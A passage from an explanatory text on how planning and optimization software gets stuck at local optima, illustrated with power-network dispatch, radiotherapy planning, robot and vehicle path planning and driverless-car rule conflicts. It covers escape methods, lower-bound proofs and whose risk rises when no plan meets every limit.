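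Planners that build a sequence of actions have a related problem when some of their goals are optional. A planetary rover's operators, for instance, might want photographs and soil samples but not require them, and the rover might not have enough power to collect them all. Coles and Coles (2013) point out in *Searching for Good Solutions in Goal-Dense Search Spaces* that if every goal is optional, every situation counts as a goal, including the one in which the rover has done nothing. Planners usually guide the search by estimating the number of steps to the goal, but that estimate is then zero everywhere, so it doesn't help them choose what to do next.

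Estimating the steps needed to achieve every optional goal gives the search a direction, but the search may then neglect a situation that is two or three steps from a modest improvement. Coles and Coles describe a conflict between searching closely around situations that are nearly better than the best plan so far and spreading out enough to find better plans elsewhere. They gave the planner several estimates for each situation, each covering a different subset of the optional goals, so that it could pursue nearby improvements first and more ambitious ones later.

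### Electricity networks: rare traps that can be expensive

After choosing which power stations will run, an operator has to decide how much each should produce. The aim is to meet demand as cheaply as possible within the limits on voltages, generators and lines. Engineers have studied this problem, called optimal power flow, since 1962. It is non-convex because the power in a line does not vary in proportion to the voltages at its ends. Even so, a co-author of a 1997 paper stated that in practice there was only one solution, and Bukhsh and colleagues found that many people still believed this.

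They tested it on eight standard networks, with between 9 and 300 junctions. For each network, they ran ordinary solvers from more than 2,000 random starting points. All successful runs on any given unmodified network led to the same solution. When they changed the demand or the limits in four of the networks, local optima appeared.

| Network | What the team changed | Optima found | Extra cost of the worst |
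|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junctions | cut demand to 60% and raised the generators' minimum reactive power | 4 | 37% |
| 39 junctions | halved demand and tightened the voltage limits | 2 | 115% |
| 39 junctions, simpler costs | the same, with every generator charging the same flat rate | 16 | 0.5% |
| 118 junctions | widened the generators' limits sevenfold | 3 | 51% |
| 300 junctions | the same as for 9 junctions | 7 | 2.5% |

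The team's online collection, the *Test Case Archive of Optimal Power Flow (OPF) Problems with Local Optima*, also includes small networks that they built or adapted to have local optima. The extra cost in its main list ranges from 0.2%, for a network of three junctions with one cable, to the 115% above. Some entries differ from those in the paper. For example, the archive lists 51% for the 9-junction network and also sets a slightly higher minimum for reactive power there.

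A fall in demand is more realistic than a sevenfold increase in generators' limits. Low demand can leave a network designed for peak demand with too much reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Reactive power affects voltages, and customers and heavily loaded lines usually absorb it. Most of the local optima in the study occurred when demand was low and there was excess reactive power, so an operator who has never encountered one on a busy afternoon could still encounter one at night.

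The two 39-junction cases show that the number of local optima is a poor guide to the harm of stopping at one. With a flat rate for every generator, there were 16 solutions with very different outputs, but they cost almost the same because only the power lost along the lines affected the difference in cost. When the cost of each extra megawatt rose with a generator's output, there were only two solutions, and one cost more than twice as much as the other.

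The starting point made a large difference here too. Engineers usually start from a "flat" guess, with every voltage at its normal value and every generator in the middle of its range. Bukhsh and colleagues randomly altered the costs in their modified networks to produce 649 cases with local optima. Even in these cases, one widely used solver stopped at a local optimum that was not the global one only 2.6% of the time from the flat start, compared with 23.2% from random starts. But in a network with just five junctions, another common solver went from the flat start to a solution 14% above the lowest cost.

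In *Empirical Investigation of Non-Convexities in Optimal Power Flow Problems*, Narimani, Molzahn and colleagues (2018) generated more than 10,000 random networks with three to five junctions, none designed to be difficult. They solved each network from several starting points and compared the best result with a lower bound on the cost. The difference was 1% or more in fewer than 10 networks. Because they kept the best of several runs, this figure doesn't measure how often a single run gets stuck. But it suggests that small networks with ordinary characteristics seldom have a severely non-convex set of feasible plans near the best solution.

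They also modified larger standard networks to make them difficult, and found large gaps between the solutions and the lower bounds. Hundreds more starts and a more systematic search found other local optima, but none was better than the first solution. They concluded that the bounds were probably too low.

In all of these cases, a local optimum wastes money and fuel but still satisfies every voltage, generator and line limit in the model, so getting stuck does not compromise safety when the operator treats it as a limit.

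### Radiotherapy: does it matter to the patient?

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), a machine aims beams at a tumour from several directions and divides each beam into many small beamlets. Software chooses the strength of each beamlet so that the tumour gets the prescribed dose and nearby organs get as little as possible. Doctors often set dose-volume limits, for example that no more than half of the rectum may receive more than a certain dose. Such limits make sense for organs that can keep working when partly damaged.

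*Optimization Formulations and Algorithms for Cancer Therapy* (Maass, 2021) uses a small example to show how such a limit creates local optima. Two beamlets pass through one small piece of a prostate tumour and two small pieces of the rectum. The tumour should get 81 gray, the unit of radiation dose, and only one piece of the rectum may get more than 20. The planner can let either piece of the rectum exceed 20 gray while protecting the other. On a graph of the two beamlet strengths, the feasible plans form an L. Each arm of the L corresponds to one of these choices and has its own local optimum, so a search that starts in the arm with the worse optimum can get stuck there.

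Each choice of which pieces of an organ to protect gives a convex problem, but there are many possible choices. If the software divides the organ into 100 pieces and up to half of them may exceed the limit, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 exceed it.

Joseph Deasy's 1997 paper *Multiple Local Minima in Radiotherapy Optimization Problems with Dose-Volume Constraints* showed that these limits can create local optima. Many early planning programs used slow random searches to avoid them. Clinics needed to know whether the local optima made any difference to real treatments, or whether they could safely use faster methods.

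In *Multiple local minima in IMRT optimization based on dose–volume criteria*, Wu and Mohan (2002) first studied an artificial cube containing a target surrounded by a sensitive organ. They chose settings that guaranteed local optima and ran a fast search 500 times from random beam strengths. The search got stuck at different local optima, and the consequences depended on the number of beams. They then did the same for two patients, one with a head or neck tumour and one with a lung tumour. They compared the scores, the doses to each organ and the pattern of beam strengths, and found that the local optima had no clinically significant effect.

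*Absence of Multiple Local Minima Effects in Intensity Modulated Optimization with Dose-Volume Constraints* (Llacer, Deasy and colleagues, 2003) reached a similar conclusion from seven clinical cases. It found no sign of local optima in 12 of 14 sets of runs, and in the other two, the different solutions led to practically identical treatment plans. Deasy's involvement gives the result some extra weight, because his own paper had warned of local optima.

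Jeraj, Wu and Mackie (2003), in *Optimizer Convergence and Local Minima Errors and Their Clinical Importance*, also found that local optima usually changed the dose only slightly, by about as much as errors in the dose calculation. But when they converted the doses into estimated chances of controlling the tumour or harming healthy tissue, some of the estimates differed by up to a factor of two. A small difference in dose can matter if it falls where the chance of harm rises steeply. The differences in dose tended to be small in all three studies, but the researchers drew different conclusions about whether they can be ignored.

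Later work mostly accepts the reassuring view for ordinary IMRT. *A nonconvex optimization approach to IMRT planning with dose-volume constraints* (2019) notes that, according to many studies, a fast search from a good starting point can find a plan with doses close to those of the global optimum. In *Illusion of convergence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed how the score changes with the beamlet strengths. They found broad plateaus at different heights, where even a sizeable change in most directions hardly affects the score. A search that reaches one of these plateaus stops improving and appears to have finished, although a lower plateau may exist. They write that this explains why clinical plans are often only locally optimal but still acceptable. Qiuwen Wu, the first author of the 2002 study, was on the team.

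Dose-volume limits may exaggerate the problem. According to *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (2013), a doctor who would accept either of two plans would probably also accept a plan with the average of their doses. Suppose a rule allows only one of two pieces of an organ to receive more than 20 gray. A plan that gives the pieces 60 and 10 gray satisfies the rule, as does one that gives them 10 and 60, but the average gives both pieces 35 gray and breaks it. If the doctor would accept the average anyway, the barrier between the two plans comes from the wording of the rule and not from the medical aim.

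A search can still get stuck at a poor plan in individual cases. In *Verification of inverse planning and treatment delivery for segmental IMRT*, adding beams generally improved the score, but a thyroid plan with five beams scored worse than plans with three or seven. Changing the starting beam strengths by 10% fixed the problem. The stuck plan had given a lower dose to the spinal cord, just as the lorry's stuck search gave a lower risk at D. This didn't improve its score, because the limit required only that the cord get less than 45 gray. But the stuck plan was worse at giving the tumour its prescribed 60 gray, and a poor dose to the tumour can also be dangerous.

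*Parameter optimization in HN‐IMRT for Elekta linacs* contains a simple test for a stuck search. The machine shapes each beam into segments, and the planners varied the minimum segment area. Lowering it from 8 to 2 square centimetres still allows every earlier plan, so the best possible plan cannot get worse. But the score of the plan the search found, where lower is better, rose from 0.150 to 0.166. With the lower limit, the search missed a plan about 10% better that it had found with the higher one.

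Without such a comparison, planners may have no way to tell whether a search is stuck. *Comparing planning time, delivery time and plan quality*, a study of three delivery methods, notes that it was difficult to know whether the software had reached a local optimum or how close it was to the best plan. The display showed how many rounds of calculation had passed, which doesn't measure either.

Most of the reassuring evidence concerns beamlet strengths, which the software can adjust smoothly. Planning is harder for newer machines that deliver volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), in which the machine moves around the patient while it delivers radiation and metal leaves keep changing the shape of the beam. *Direct leaf trajectory optimization for volumetric modulated arc therapy planning* (2013) explains that, without dose-volume limits, planners can state the choice of beamlet strengths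 as a convex problem, but they generally can't do so for arc therapy. Averaging two plans also no longer helps much, because the machine would have to deliver both arcs at half strength.

*Latent Space Arc Therapy Optimization* (2021) describes the two main approaches used in clinics. One starts with simple beam shapes based on the outline of the tumour and improves them with a random search. The other solves a convex problem for the beam strengths, then starts a local search from that solution. Neither is expected to reach the global optimum, though the resulting plans can still be very good. The studies of 2002 and 2003 did not test arc therapy machines, so their results can't show how much arc therapy loses by stopping at a local optimum.

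### When the loss is serious

A stuck search does little harm if many different plans are almost equally good. This usually seems to be the case with thousands of adjustable beamlets, where weakening one and strengthening others can leave the dose nearly unchanged. It is also true of a power network in which every generator charges the same price. Getting stuck is more dangerous when the alternatives are few and differ sharply, as with the lorry's routes or the 39-junction network with two solutions.

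Who bears the loss from a local optimum depends on how safety enters the calculation. If safety is a limit, a plan at a local optimum still meets it, and the operator loses time or money. If safety is all or part of the score, the people at risk can end up less safe than they would be under a better plan.

Averages can also make the problem look smaller than it is. If 2.6% of searches get stuck and each then has a 50% higher cost, the average loss is only 1.3%. A grid operator who solves thousands of such problems a year might reasonably accept that, but a cancer patient has only one treatment plan, and a low average loss doesn't help if the search for that plan gets stuck.

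The losses also don't always even out over time, because most local searches give the same answer whenever they start from the same point with the same data. A planner that gets stuck at a local optimum on a regular route therefore gets stuck there every day. If the operator's score is T + R and the search always starts from A, every lorry takes B, and over a million journeys about 40 more people die than if the search had found D.

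## How planners escape local optima and bound the loss

Suppose the lorry's planner has stopped at D, which scores 150 under 2T + R, and has not found B, which scores 130. More search might find B. If the planner instead proved that no plan can score below 125, the operator would know that D is at most 25 points worse than the best plan. Escaping a local optimum and proving a bound need different methods, and a planner can do either without the other. It may find B without proving that B is the best, or prove that D is within 20% of the lower bound without finding B.

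### Starting again

The simplest way to escape is to run the local search again from other starting points and keep the best result. If each start has a probability p of reaching the best region, n independent starts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, a single start misses 80% of the time, ten starts all miss 11% of the time, and 21 starts all miss less than 1% of the time.

In practice nobody knows p, the chance that a single start reaches the best region, because measuring it would require knowing which region is best. Agreement between searches is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten searches would all miss a better region 11% of the time if each had a 20% chance of reaching it. Bukhsh and colleagues ran more than 2,000 starts on each electricity network, but 2,000 starts would still miss a region with p = 0.001 about 14% of the time.

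The starts may not be independent either. If an engineer makes all ten by slightly changing yesterday's route, they may all lie in the same region, in which case ten searches are no better than one. Even well-spread starts can waste effort. Ganiban, Pavlasek and Açıkmeşe (2025) point out in *A Sequential Operator-Splitting Framework for Exploration of Nonconvex Trajectory Optimization Solution Spaces* that separate searches share no information about the regions they have covered, so several may converge on the same local optimum.

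### Accepting a worse plan for a while

Simulated annealing lets a single search climb out of a local optimum. At each step the search picks a neighbouring plan at random. It always moves there if the score is better. If the score is worse by Δ, it moves with probability

exp(−Δ/τ)

where τ is called the temperature. The search starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, as a metalworker cools hot metal slowly to remove defects. No lorry drives the worse plans along the way, and the planner keeps a record of the best plan it has visited.

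On the lorry's list of four plans, moving from D to C worsens the score by 2 points, and moving from B to C worsens it by 22.

| Temperature τ | Chance of accepting the step from D to C | Chance of accepting the step from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | almost zero |

At a temperature of 2, the search leaves D easily and almost never leaves B. It takes about seven steps on average to get from D to B. At a temperature of 20, it leaves B too often to settle there, and at 0.5 it may stay at D for a long time.

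The right temperature depends on the score. Under T + R, where D is the best plan, a search at B has to accept a step that is 7 points worse to reach C. At a temperature of 2, it accepts that step only 3% of the time, so a temperature that worked well under one weighting can, under another, leave the search at a plan with five times the risk of D. If the temperature falls slowly enough, the chance of ending at the best plan approaches 100%, but the schedule that guarantees this is usually too slow to use.

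A planner can also escape a local optimum by keeping a population of plans and combining parts of different ones. Suppose a robot's best path goes left of one pillar and right of the next. If the population contains a path that goes left of both and another that goes right of both, joining the start of the first to the end of the second between the pillars gives the best path. This works only while the population stays varied, and it fails if every path goes left of both pillars.

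### Changing the problem to open a way out

A planner can also escape by splitting its single score into several objectives during the search. If it scores time and risk separately at D and keeps every plan that no other plan dominates, it keeps C, because C is quicker than D. From C it finds B, and it can then apply the original score to all the plans it has kept.

The same method works for the town that needs 100 megawatts, where a search that switched one station at a time got stuck with station X. If the planner treats a power shortfall as a second objective to minimize instead of forbidding it, the search can get away from station X by passing through plans that supply too little power.

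| Stations running | Cost per day | Shortfall (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| X | £10,000 | 0 |
| none | £0 | 100 |
| Y | £4,000 | 50 |
| Y and Z | £8,000 | 0 |

Each row differs from the one before by one switch. None of the first three plans dominates another, so the search keeps all three. The fourth dominates the first. The planner must restore the limit at the end, or it might return a plan that leaves the town in the dark. It also has to store more plans, and their number can grow very quickly when there are many objectives.

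Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *An Iterative Approach to Improving Solution Quality*, reshape the problem differently to improve on two common practices in power networks. Restarting from many random points is slow, and starting from the previous solution tends to leave the system at the same local optimum.

Their method starts with an ordinary solver, which finds a locally optimal plan and calculates how much the total cost would change if demand at each junction changed slightly. The method then drops the requirement that supply match demand and instead penalizes any shortfall at those rates. It solves this altered problem and uses the result as a new starting point for the original one.

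In their simplest example, which resembles the single power line that Bukhsh and colleagues studied, a search can get stuck at the more wasteful of two settings. The altered problem uses prices from that worse setting, but its only minimum lies near the better one.

Zhang and Zhang proved that the method escapes such local optima in networks without rings, if the voltage magnitudes are fixed and the solver always moves downhill. There is no proof that it works in every network with rings, but in simulated networks of 3, 9 and 22 junctions, which did include rings, one round moved the search from a local optimum to the global one. Each round solves the original problem twice and the altered one once, so it takes much less computation than hundreds of restarts.

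### Searches that pull one another out

Ganiban and colleagues linked several searches for a vehicle's path. The standard method they built on starts with a guessed path, replaces the problem with a convex approximation that is accurate near that path, solves it, and repeats from the new path. A penalty for moving too far keeps the approximation accurate but also keeps the search near its first guess.

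The linked version runs several searches from different guesses. It replaces that penalty with one for straying from a shared path, so each search minimises

approximate cost + (ρ/2) × (distance from the shared path, with a correction)²

where ρ sets how strongly the searches pull together. After each round, the method averages the paths and adjusts the average to meet approximate versions of the limits, which gives the new shared path. It also updates each search's correction, which adds up that search's past disagreements with the shared path. The rounds continue until all the searches agree.

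In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to get past three obstacles at constant speed. The initial guesses were a straight line and an arc to either side. When the searches ran separately, the one that started from the straight line reached a path with a cost of 0.155, and the two that started from arcs each reached a path with a cost of 0.230. When the searches were linked, all three reached the path with a cost of 0.155.

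For the second test, the team set a low penalty for crossing one corridor between the obstacles and a high penalty for crossing another. None of the three guesses went through the low-penalty corridor.

| Method | Lowest cost found | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate searches | −0.136 | 28 |
| Four separate searches, one guess through the cheap corridor | −0.715 | 31 |
| Three linked searches | −0.715 | 33 |

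The linked searches found the better corridor even though no starting guess passed through it. The team had earlier placed the fourth guess there because they could see the answer on a map, which is rarely possible in a problem with dozens of dimensions.

Two small simulations can't show how often the method works, and it isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum. It also returns a single path, which Ganiban and colleagues count as an advantage because nobody has to choose among several results. For the lorry this could be a drawback, because an operator might want to see both B and D.

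### Gradients combined with random changes

*Beyond Pure Sampling* (Aoyama, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that push paths apart. They first improve up to eight paths in parallel by following the gradient, the direction that improves the objective function fastest. They then change every path except the best one and repeat.

The controller changes its paths more in directions where the cost is nearly flat and less where it rises steeply, so it can explore without ruining the paths it has already improved. A temperature parameter controls the overall size of the changes. One version scatters new paths at random around the best one. Another, which did well most consistently, adds a repulsive force that grows as paths get closer, so that they don't all end up in the same region.

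The team tested these controllers on four simulated robots that had to reach a target through fields of obstacles, some with dead ends. They compared them with one controller that only follows the gradient and three that only sample random movements. The car and the quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) had 16 layouts each, and the legged robots had ten. Each controller with a random element ran ten times per layout. The table shows how often a robot reached its target without breaking an obstacle limit.

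| Simulated robot | Gradient only | Gradient and repulsion | Best of the sampling controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40% | 82% | 78% |
| Quadrotor | 38% | 83% | 75% |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 20% | 80% | 54% |
| Four-legged Barkour | 10% | 91% | 43% |

The Barkour result depends on what counts as acceptable movement. The team had tuned the controllers to discourage the robot from spinning as it walked. Without that restriction, one of the sampling controllers succeeded 95% of the time, but the robot reached the target by spinning, which the team thought unsuitable for real hardware.

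The combined method also has a safety weakness because it treats obstacles as a penalty in the score, which lets a path cut slightly into one. In about 12% of the car's runs, the version with repulsion reached the target but broke an obstacle limit, by a very small amount on average. The sampling controllers gave almost no weight to paths that hit an obstacle, and they never broke a limit in runs where they reached the target.

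Aoyama and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor among virtual obstacles. With the gradient alone, it reached the target safely in 1 of 9 flights, and in 4 others it reached the target but passed through an obstacle. With repulsion, it reached the target safely in 10 of 12 flights, which is a large difference, though the number of flights is small.

Extra exploration takes time. In simulations of the car and the quadrotor, the combined controllers took 24 to 37 milliseconds to compute each step, while a sampling controller took 2 to 4. The simulated car needed a new command every 20 milliseconds and the quadrotor every 10, so the combined controllers were too slow for both, although Aoyama and colleagues write that they meet real-time requirements. The real quadrotor received an update only every 100 milliseconds, which left enough time.

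### Proving that no plan is much better

None of these methods can show how much better an undiscovered plan might be. A planner needs a lower bound to show that, and it can get one from a convex relaxation.

In a power network, the non-convexity comes from products of the voltages at the ends of each line. *A Method for Quickly Bounding the Optimal Objective Value* (Barzegar, Molzahn and Su, 2018) describes a relaxation that treats each product as a separate unknown, so every flow becomes a simple sum of unknowns. The only remaining non-convex requirement is that the unknowns be products of a single set of voltages.

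With two voltages x and y, the unknowns are a = x², b = y² and c = xy. Real voltages always satisfy ab = c². The relaxation requires only that a and b not be negative and that

ab ≥ c²

which is a convex condition. Every real plan still satisfies it, but so do some combinations that no real voltages could produce. The cheapest solution to the relaxed problem therefore costs no more than the cheapest real plan, and a convex solver can find it without getting stuck. If that solution happens to satisfy ab = c², it is a real plan and the global optimum.

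Otherwise the planner runs an ordinary local solver on the original problem. The solver produces a real plan, and the relaxation gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. A tiny gap between the plan's cost and this bound certifies that the plan is almost optimal, however the solver found it.

Relaxations vary in how tight they are and how long they take to solve. Barzegar and colleagues compared several on the same local solutions. They divided the gap by the plan's cost rather than by the bound, which makes large gaps look somewhat smaller.

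| Network | Gap and time with a quick relaxation | Gap and time with a tight relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,736 junctions, typical conditions | 0.3% in 1.3 seconds | under 0.001% in 277 seconds |
| about 3,400 junctions, typical conditions | 14.9% in 1.7 seconds | 0.07% in 449 seconds |
| about 3,400 junctions, congested | 45.8% in 1.6 seconds | 0.01% in 284 seconds |
| 118 junctions, congested | 44.1% in 0.1 seconds | 31.5% in 0.8 seconds |

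Judging by the quick relaxation in the third row, the plan might cost almost twice as much as necessary. The tight relaxation proved that the same plan was within about 0.01% of the best, so the large gap came almost entirely from the quick relaxation's poor bound.

The last row is harder to interpret. The plan cost $10,325 an hour, and even the tight relaxation proved only that no plan could cost less than about $7,073. The best plan could cost anything between those two figures, although the bound may be too low, as Narimani and colleagues suspected of their own bound.

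Barzegar and colleagues' method uses Lagrange multipliers from the local solution to speed up the proof. Any set of multipliers that passes certain mathematical checks gives a valid lower bound, but some sets give tighter bounds than others. The method keeps most of the local solution's multipliers and recalculates only those that fail the checks or nearly fail. On the first network in the table, this cut the time from 277 seconds to 50 and left almost no gap. When they tightened the limits on voltage angles in that network, the method left a gap of 38.9%, while the full calculation left 0.6%.

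### Branch and bound

When a relaxation leaves a wide gap, branch and bound can narrow it by splitting the problem into parts. For example, if a local solver has found a plan that costs £131,000 a day and the relaxation gives a lower bound of £120,000, the gap is £11,000 a day.

The planner splits the permitted range of one voltage in half and solves the relaxation again for each half. In the upper half, the bound is £133,000. Every plan there costs more than the best plan found so far, so the planner discards that half without searching it. In the lower half, the bound is £125,000. This becomes the bound for the whole problem, and the gap falls from 9.2% to 4.8%.

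The planner then splits the lower half again and gets bounds of £128,000 and £130,000. A local search in the first part finds a new plan that costs £129,000. The planner can now discard the second part, and the remaining gap is 0.8%. It continues until the gap is as small as the operator wants.

Splitting works because relaxations are more accurate over shorter ranges. For example, a simple relaxation of x² between a and b allows every value from the curve up to the straight line that joins its ends. The largest error is (b − a)²/4, so halving the range cuts the largest error to a quarter.

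Splitting can create too many parts to examine. Each junction's voltage has two components, so halving every range once in a network of 118 junctions would create 2²³⁶ parts, or about 10⁷¹. The method is practical only if it can discard most of them early. In *Scalable Global Optimization for AC-OPF via Quadratic Convex Relaxation and Branch-and-Bound* (2025), splitting left a much smaller gap than the relaxation alone in most of the listed networks, but it took more computing time.

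*Data-Boosted Optimization for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Repiso, Pineda and Morales, 2025) compares branch and bound with local solvers on networks of 14, 39, 57 and 118 junctions, using both the standard versions and versions altered to create local optima. Branch and bound remained slow even with help from past data, while the local solvers often found the global optimum, including in difficult cases with several local optima. On these networks, most of the computing time therefore went to proving that a plan was optimal rather than finding a better one.

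They also tried to speed up branch and bound by searching only the range of voltages that had been optimal on similar past occasions. This weakens the proof because it then covers only that range. The range rarely excluded the true optimum, but it did so in networks that were among the most prone to local optima, where an operator most needs the proof.

### When a local search is enough

Some non-convex problems have no harmful local optima, so a local search that converges always finds the best plan. Zhou and Low (2021), in *Conditions for Exact Convex Relaxation and No Spurious Local Optima*, give a general test for this when the cost is convex. Every point that the relaxation allows but the real problem does not must have a path to a real plan. Along that path, the cost must never rise and must end lower than it started, and the distance from the set of real plans must never grow.

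Suppose a search has stopped at plan x, although a better plan y exists. The cost is convex, so it falls along the straight line from x to y, but the line passes through points that only the relaxation allows. From each of these points, a path leads back to a real plan at a lower cost. As the points get closer to x, their paths approach a route that starts at x, stays within the real limits and never increases the cost. The search can therefore leave x without accepting a worse plan. A slightly stronger condition, that the cost falls by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance, also rules out flat stretches where a search could stall.

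Zhou and Low proved that a power network passes the test if it meets these conditions:

- It has at least one feasible plan and no rings.
- The cost is convex and rises with the power that each junction supplies.
- The limits on current in the lines are below a threshold that they expect most networks to meet.
- No junction has a lower limit on the net power it supplies, so each can absorb as much as arrives.

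Local distribution networks generally have no rings, but the last condition is hard to meet because it fails whenever a customer must receive an exact amount of power. This is why the network Bukhsh and colleagues studied, a single line between one generator and one customer, could have a local optimum despite having no ring. They also created local optima in larger networks by raising another lower limit of this kind, the generators' minimum reactive power.

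If the conditions fail, an operator can still try to bound the damage in advance. *Convex model to evaluate worst-case performance of local search* (Glista and Sojoudi, 2020) calculates a cost that no local optimum can exceed. In a network with two junctions, this upper bound was only 8.7% above the lower bound for the best plan, so any local search would do fairly well. In a network with 14 junctions, it was 128% above. This bound can be far above the worst local optimum, so a large gap doesn't show that a bad local optimum exists. Random restarts can find bad local optima but can't show that there are no worse ones.

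### The cost of escape and proof

Escaping a local optimum or proving a bound on the loss delays action. The planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues tested for driverless vehicles typically needed 28 milliseconds per solution. If a car replans ten times a second, it has time for three starts in sequence. If each start has a probability of p = 0.2 of reaching the best region, all three miss it 51% of the time. More processors would help because restarts can run in parallel, but the car keeps moving while it waits for a better plan.

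Proving a bound can take even longer. Solving the tight relaxation for the typical network with about 3,400 junctions took seven and a half minutes, so an operator who sends new instructions every five minutes would receive the proof after the plan had expired. The operator would do better to act on the local solution at once and compute the bound in the background. If the gap between the solution and the bound turns out to be large at certain hours, engineers can use more starting points or a better search for those hours.

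Even a gap of zero proves only that a plan is optimal in the model. Repiso and colleagues note that the electricity industry often uses a simplified, linear model of power flow, which is fast but less accurate. With a convex cost, every local optimum in this model is also a global optimum, and a solver can prove that its plan is the cheapest. But the model fixes every voltage at its normal value, so the solver can't rule out a plan that would push a real voltage outside its limits. Similarly, a proof that D is the lorry's safest plan would not account for roadworks on the bypass that were missing from the map.

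## When no acceptable plan is found in time

A planner can fail to find an acceptable plan for three reasons. The limits may contradict one another, so that no plan can meet them all. An acceptable plan may exist, but the search ran out of time before reaching it. Or the search may be stuck at a plan that breaks a limit, and wrongly report that no acceptable plan exists. The operator sees the same empty screen in all three cases but needs to respond differently to each.

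### Contradiction, lateness and false alarms

No plan for the lorry meets both the 60-minute limit and the risk limit of 40, so more computing won't help. Someone has to loosen a limit or add options.

Now suppose the operator allows up to 70 minutes and a risk of at most 20. D meets both limits, but if the planner has scored only A and B by the deadline, it has found no acceptable plan, though a few more seconds might be enough. The remedy is to give the planner more time or a faster search, without changing the limits.

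Under the same limits, a search that changes one stretch of road at a time would get stuck at C again. C is 22 over the risk limit and its neighbours are further over, so the search reports failure although D is feasible. Pries and colleagues saw a robot path get caught in the hollow of an obstacle in the same way. The solution is to start the search from a new point or let it make bigger changes.

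Showing that a set of limits can't all be met requires a proof, which methods that compute lower bounds can provide. For example, if the planner proves that every plan of up to 60 minutes has a risk of at least 41, no plan can meet both a 60-minute limit and a risk limit of 40. Finding a single plan that meets every limit, by any method, shows that the limits are compatible. If a search runs out of time with neither a plan nor a proof, it remains unknown whether the limits are compatible. The same is true when a local search reports failure, because it has checked only nearby plans. Restarting it may turn up a feasible plan, but further failures don't prove that none exists. Planning software should therefore distinguish "proved impossible" from "not found".

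A car in traffic has no time to work out which of these has happened. It has to do something safe first, and engineers can diagnose the cause later.

### Repairing limits that conflict

In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) repair conflicting rules for a driverless car. They write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that apply over a period of time. The logic gives each rule a score ρ, which is negative if the car breaks the rule. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian for the next two seconds, ρ is the smallest distance in that time minus 2, so a closest approach of 1.5 metres scores −0.5.

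The method first separates rules that the car may never break from rules that it may loosen. It gives each rule k in the second group an allowance δₖ, which cannot be negative, and looks for the plan that minimises

δ₁ + δ₂ + … subject to ρₖ ≥ −δₖ for each of these rules

The rules are compatible if the minimum total breach is zero. A positive minimum means that they conflict, and is the smallest total breach that makes a plan possible. This test is reliable only if the solver finds the true minimum, because a local search could stop at a positive value when the minimum is zero. Wu and Lyu avoid this by simplifying the model of the car's motion so that an exact solver can handle the problem.

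Several plans may share the smallest total breach but divide it differently. The second step therefore lets the total rise a little and computes a Pareto front, with the risk to each nearby road user as a separate objective. That risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by its severity and the person's vulnerability. The planner minimises one person's risk while capping the others' risks at various levels, then discards dominated plans. The third step picks the remaining plan that changes the car's intended steering and acceleration least.

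In one of their simulations, the first step alone leaves a car in danger. The car is waiting at a red light behind two others when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind, and the only escape is an emergency lane that the traffic rules forbid. The first step finds the smallest possible breach, so the car edges only slightly into that lane. When the second step is added, the car accelerates and steers further in, which breaks the lane rule more but gets it away from the likely point of impact. The smallest breach is a poor guide to safety because the sum used to measure it counts a metre of forbidden lane the same as a metre of lost distance from a cyclist.

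*Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) compares this kind of repair with two simpler responses. In its simulation, a car is approaching a junction with an ambulance close behind when a hidden pedestrian steps out. The car is supposed to stay in its lane, at least 3 metres from the pedestrian and at least 5 metres from the ambulance.

| Response when no plan meets every limit | Result in the simulation |
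|---|---|
| Brake by default | The car collides with the ambulance |
| Smallest total breach | The car slows to a stop and nearly hits the pedestrian |
| Trade-offs among other people's risks | The car leaves its lane and passes the pedestrian with room to spare |

The repair is far too slow for a real car. The simulated car needed a new command every 0.1 seconds, but computing the trade-offs at the junction took 1.09 to 2.67 seconds, depending on how many caps the planner tried. In a motorway emergency with three other road users to protect, it took 6.8 to 44.8 seconds, although the simulated event lasted 5 seconds. Wu and Lyu computed the manoeuvres in advance and say that the times do not demonstrate real-time performance.

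More road users make this much worse. With n road users and d caps to try for each, the planner solves n × dⁿ⁻¹ problems. With five caps each, three road users give 75 problems and five road users give 3,125, which would take about half an hour at the speed of the motorway test.

The estimates of risk are also rough, because the planner judged each plan against only ten random predictions of how the others would move.

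### Whose risk goes up

A vehicle can leave its lane without endangering anyone, but reducing the minimum distance it keeps from a pedestrian puts that person at more risk without their consent, often for someone else's benefit.

Someone may have to bear more risk whatever the car does. In the junction test, braking by default looked neutral but put the whole burden on the ambulance. Computing the trade-offs removes plans that are worse for one person and better for nobody, but it can't determine which of two people should bear a risk when one of them has to.

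In the final step, Wu and Lyu pick the plan closest to the car's original controls "to avoid assigning preferences to agents", but this rule still determines which agent bears more risk. Suppose one plan gives the pedestrian a 10% chance of being hit and the ambulance 2%, while another reverses those figures but requires more braking. If the car was going to drive straight on, the first plan is closer to its original controls, so the pedestrian bears the larger risk because of what the car was already doing.

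Deciding which rules are strict and which are flexible is also a moral choice. In the 2026 paper with the runaway vehicle, the only strict rule in either scenario is that the car must stay in the drivable area, while the rule on distance from pedestrians is flexible. If the drivable area ends at the kerb, the planner would pass too close to a pedestrian rather than mount an empty pavement.

Even the risk formula involves an implicit comparison between people. It gives a pedestrian three times the vulnerability value of an ambulance. But severity depends partly on mass, and with the paper's masses, an impact at the same relative speed scores about 17 times higher for the ambulance. Overall, an equally likely collision counts almost six times as much for the ambulance as for the pedestrian. This makes no difference while the two risks are separate objectives, because multiplying one objective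 by a constant doesn't change which plans dominate, but it would matter if an engineer added the risks together.

The method tested at the junction keeps some protection for each person by capping how far each limit can move. A required distance of 2 metres might shrink to 1 metre but no further. With these caps, the repair can also fail, and the car then needs a plan it prepared earlier.

### Keeping a way to stop

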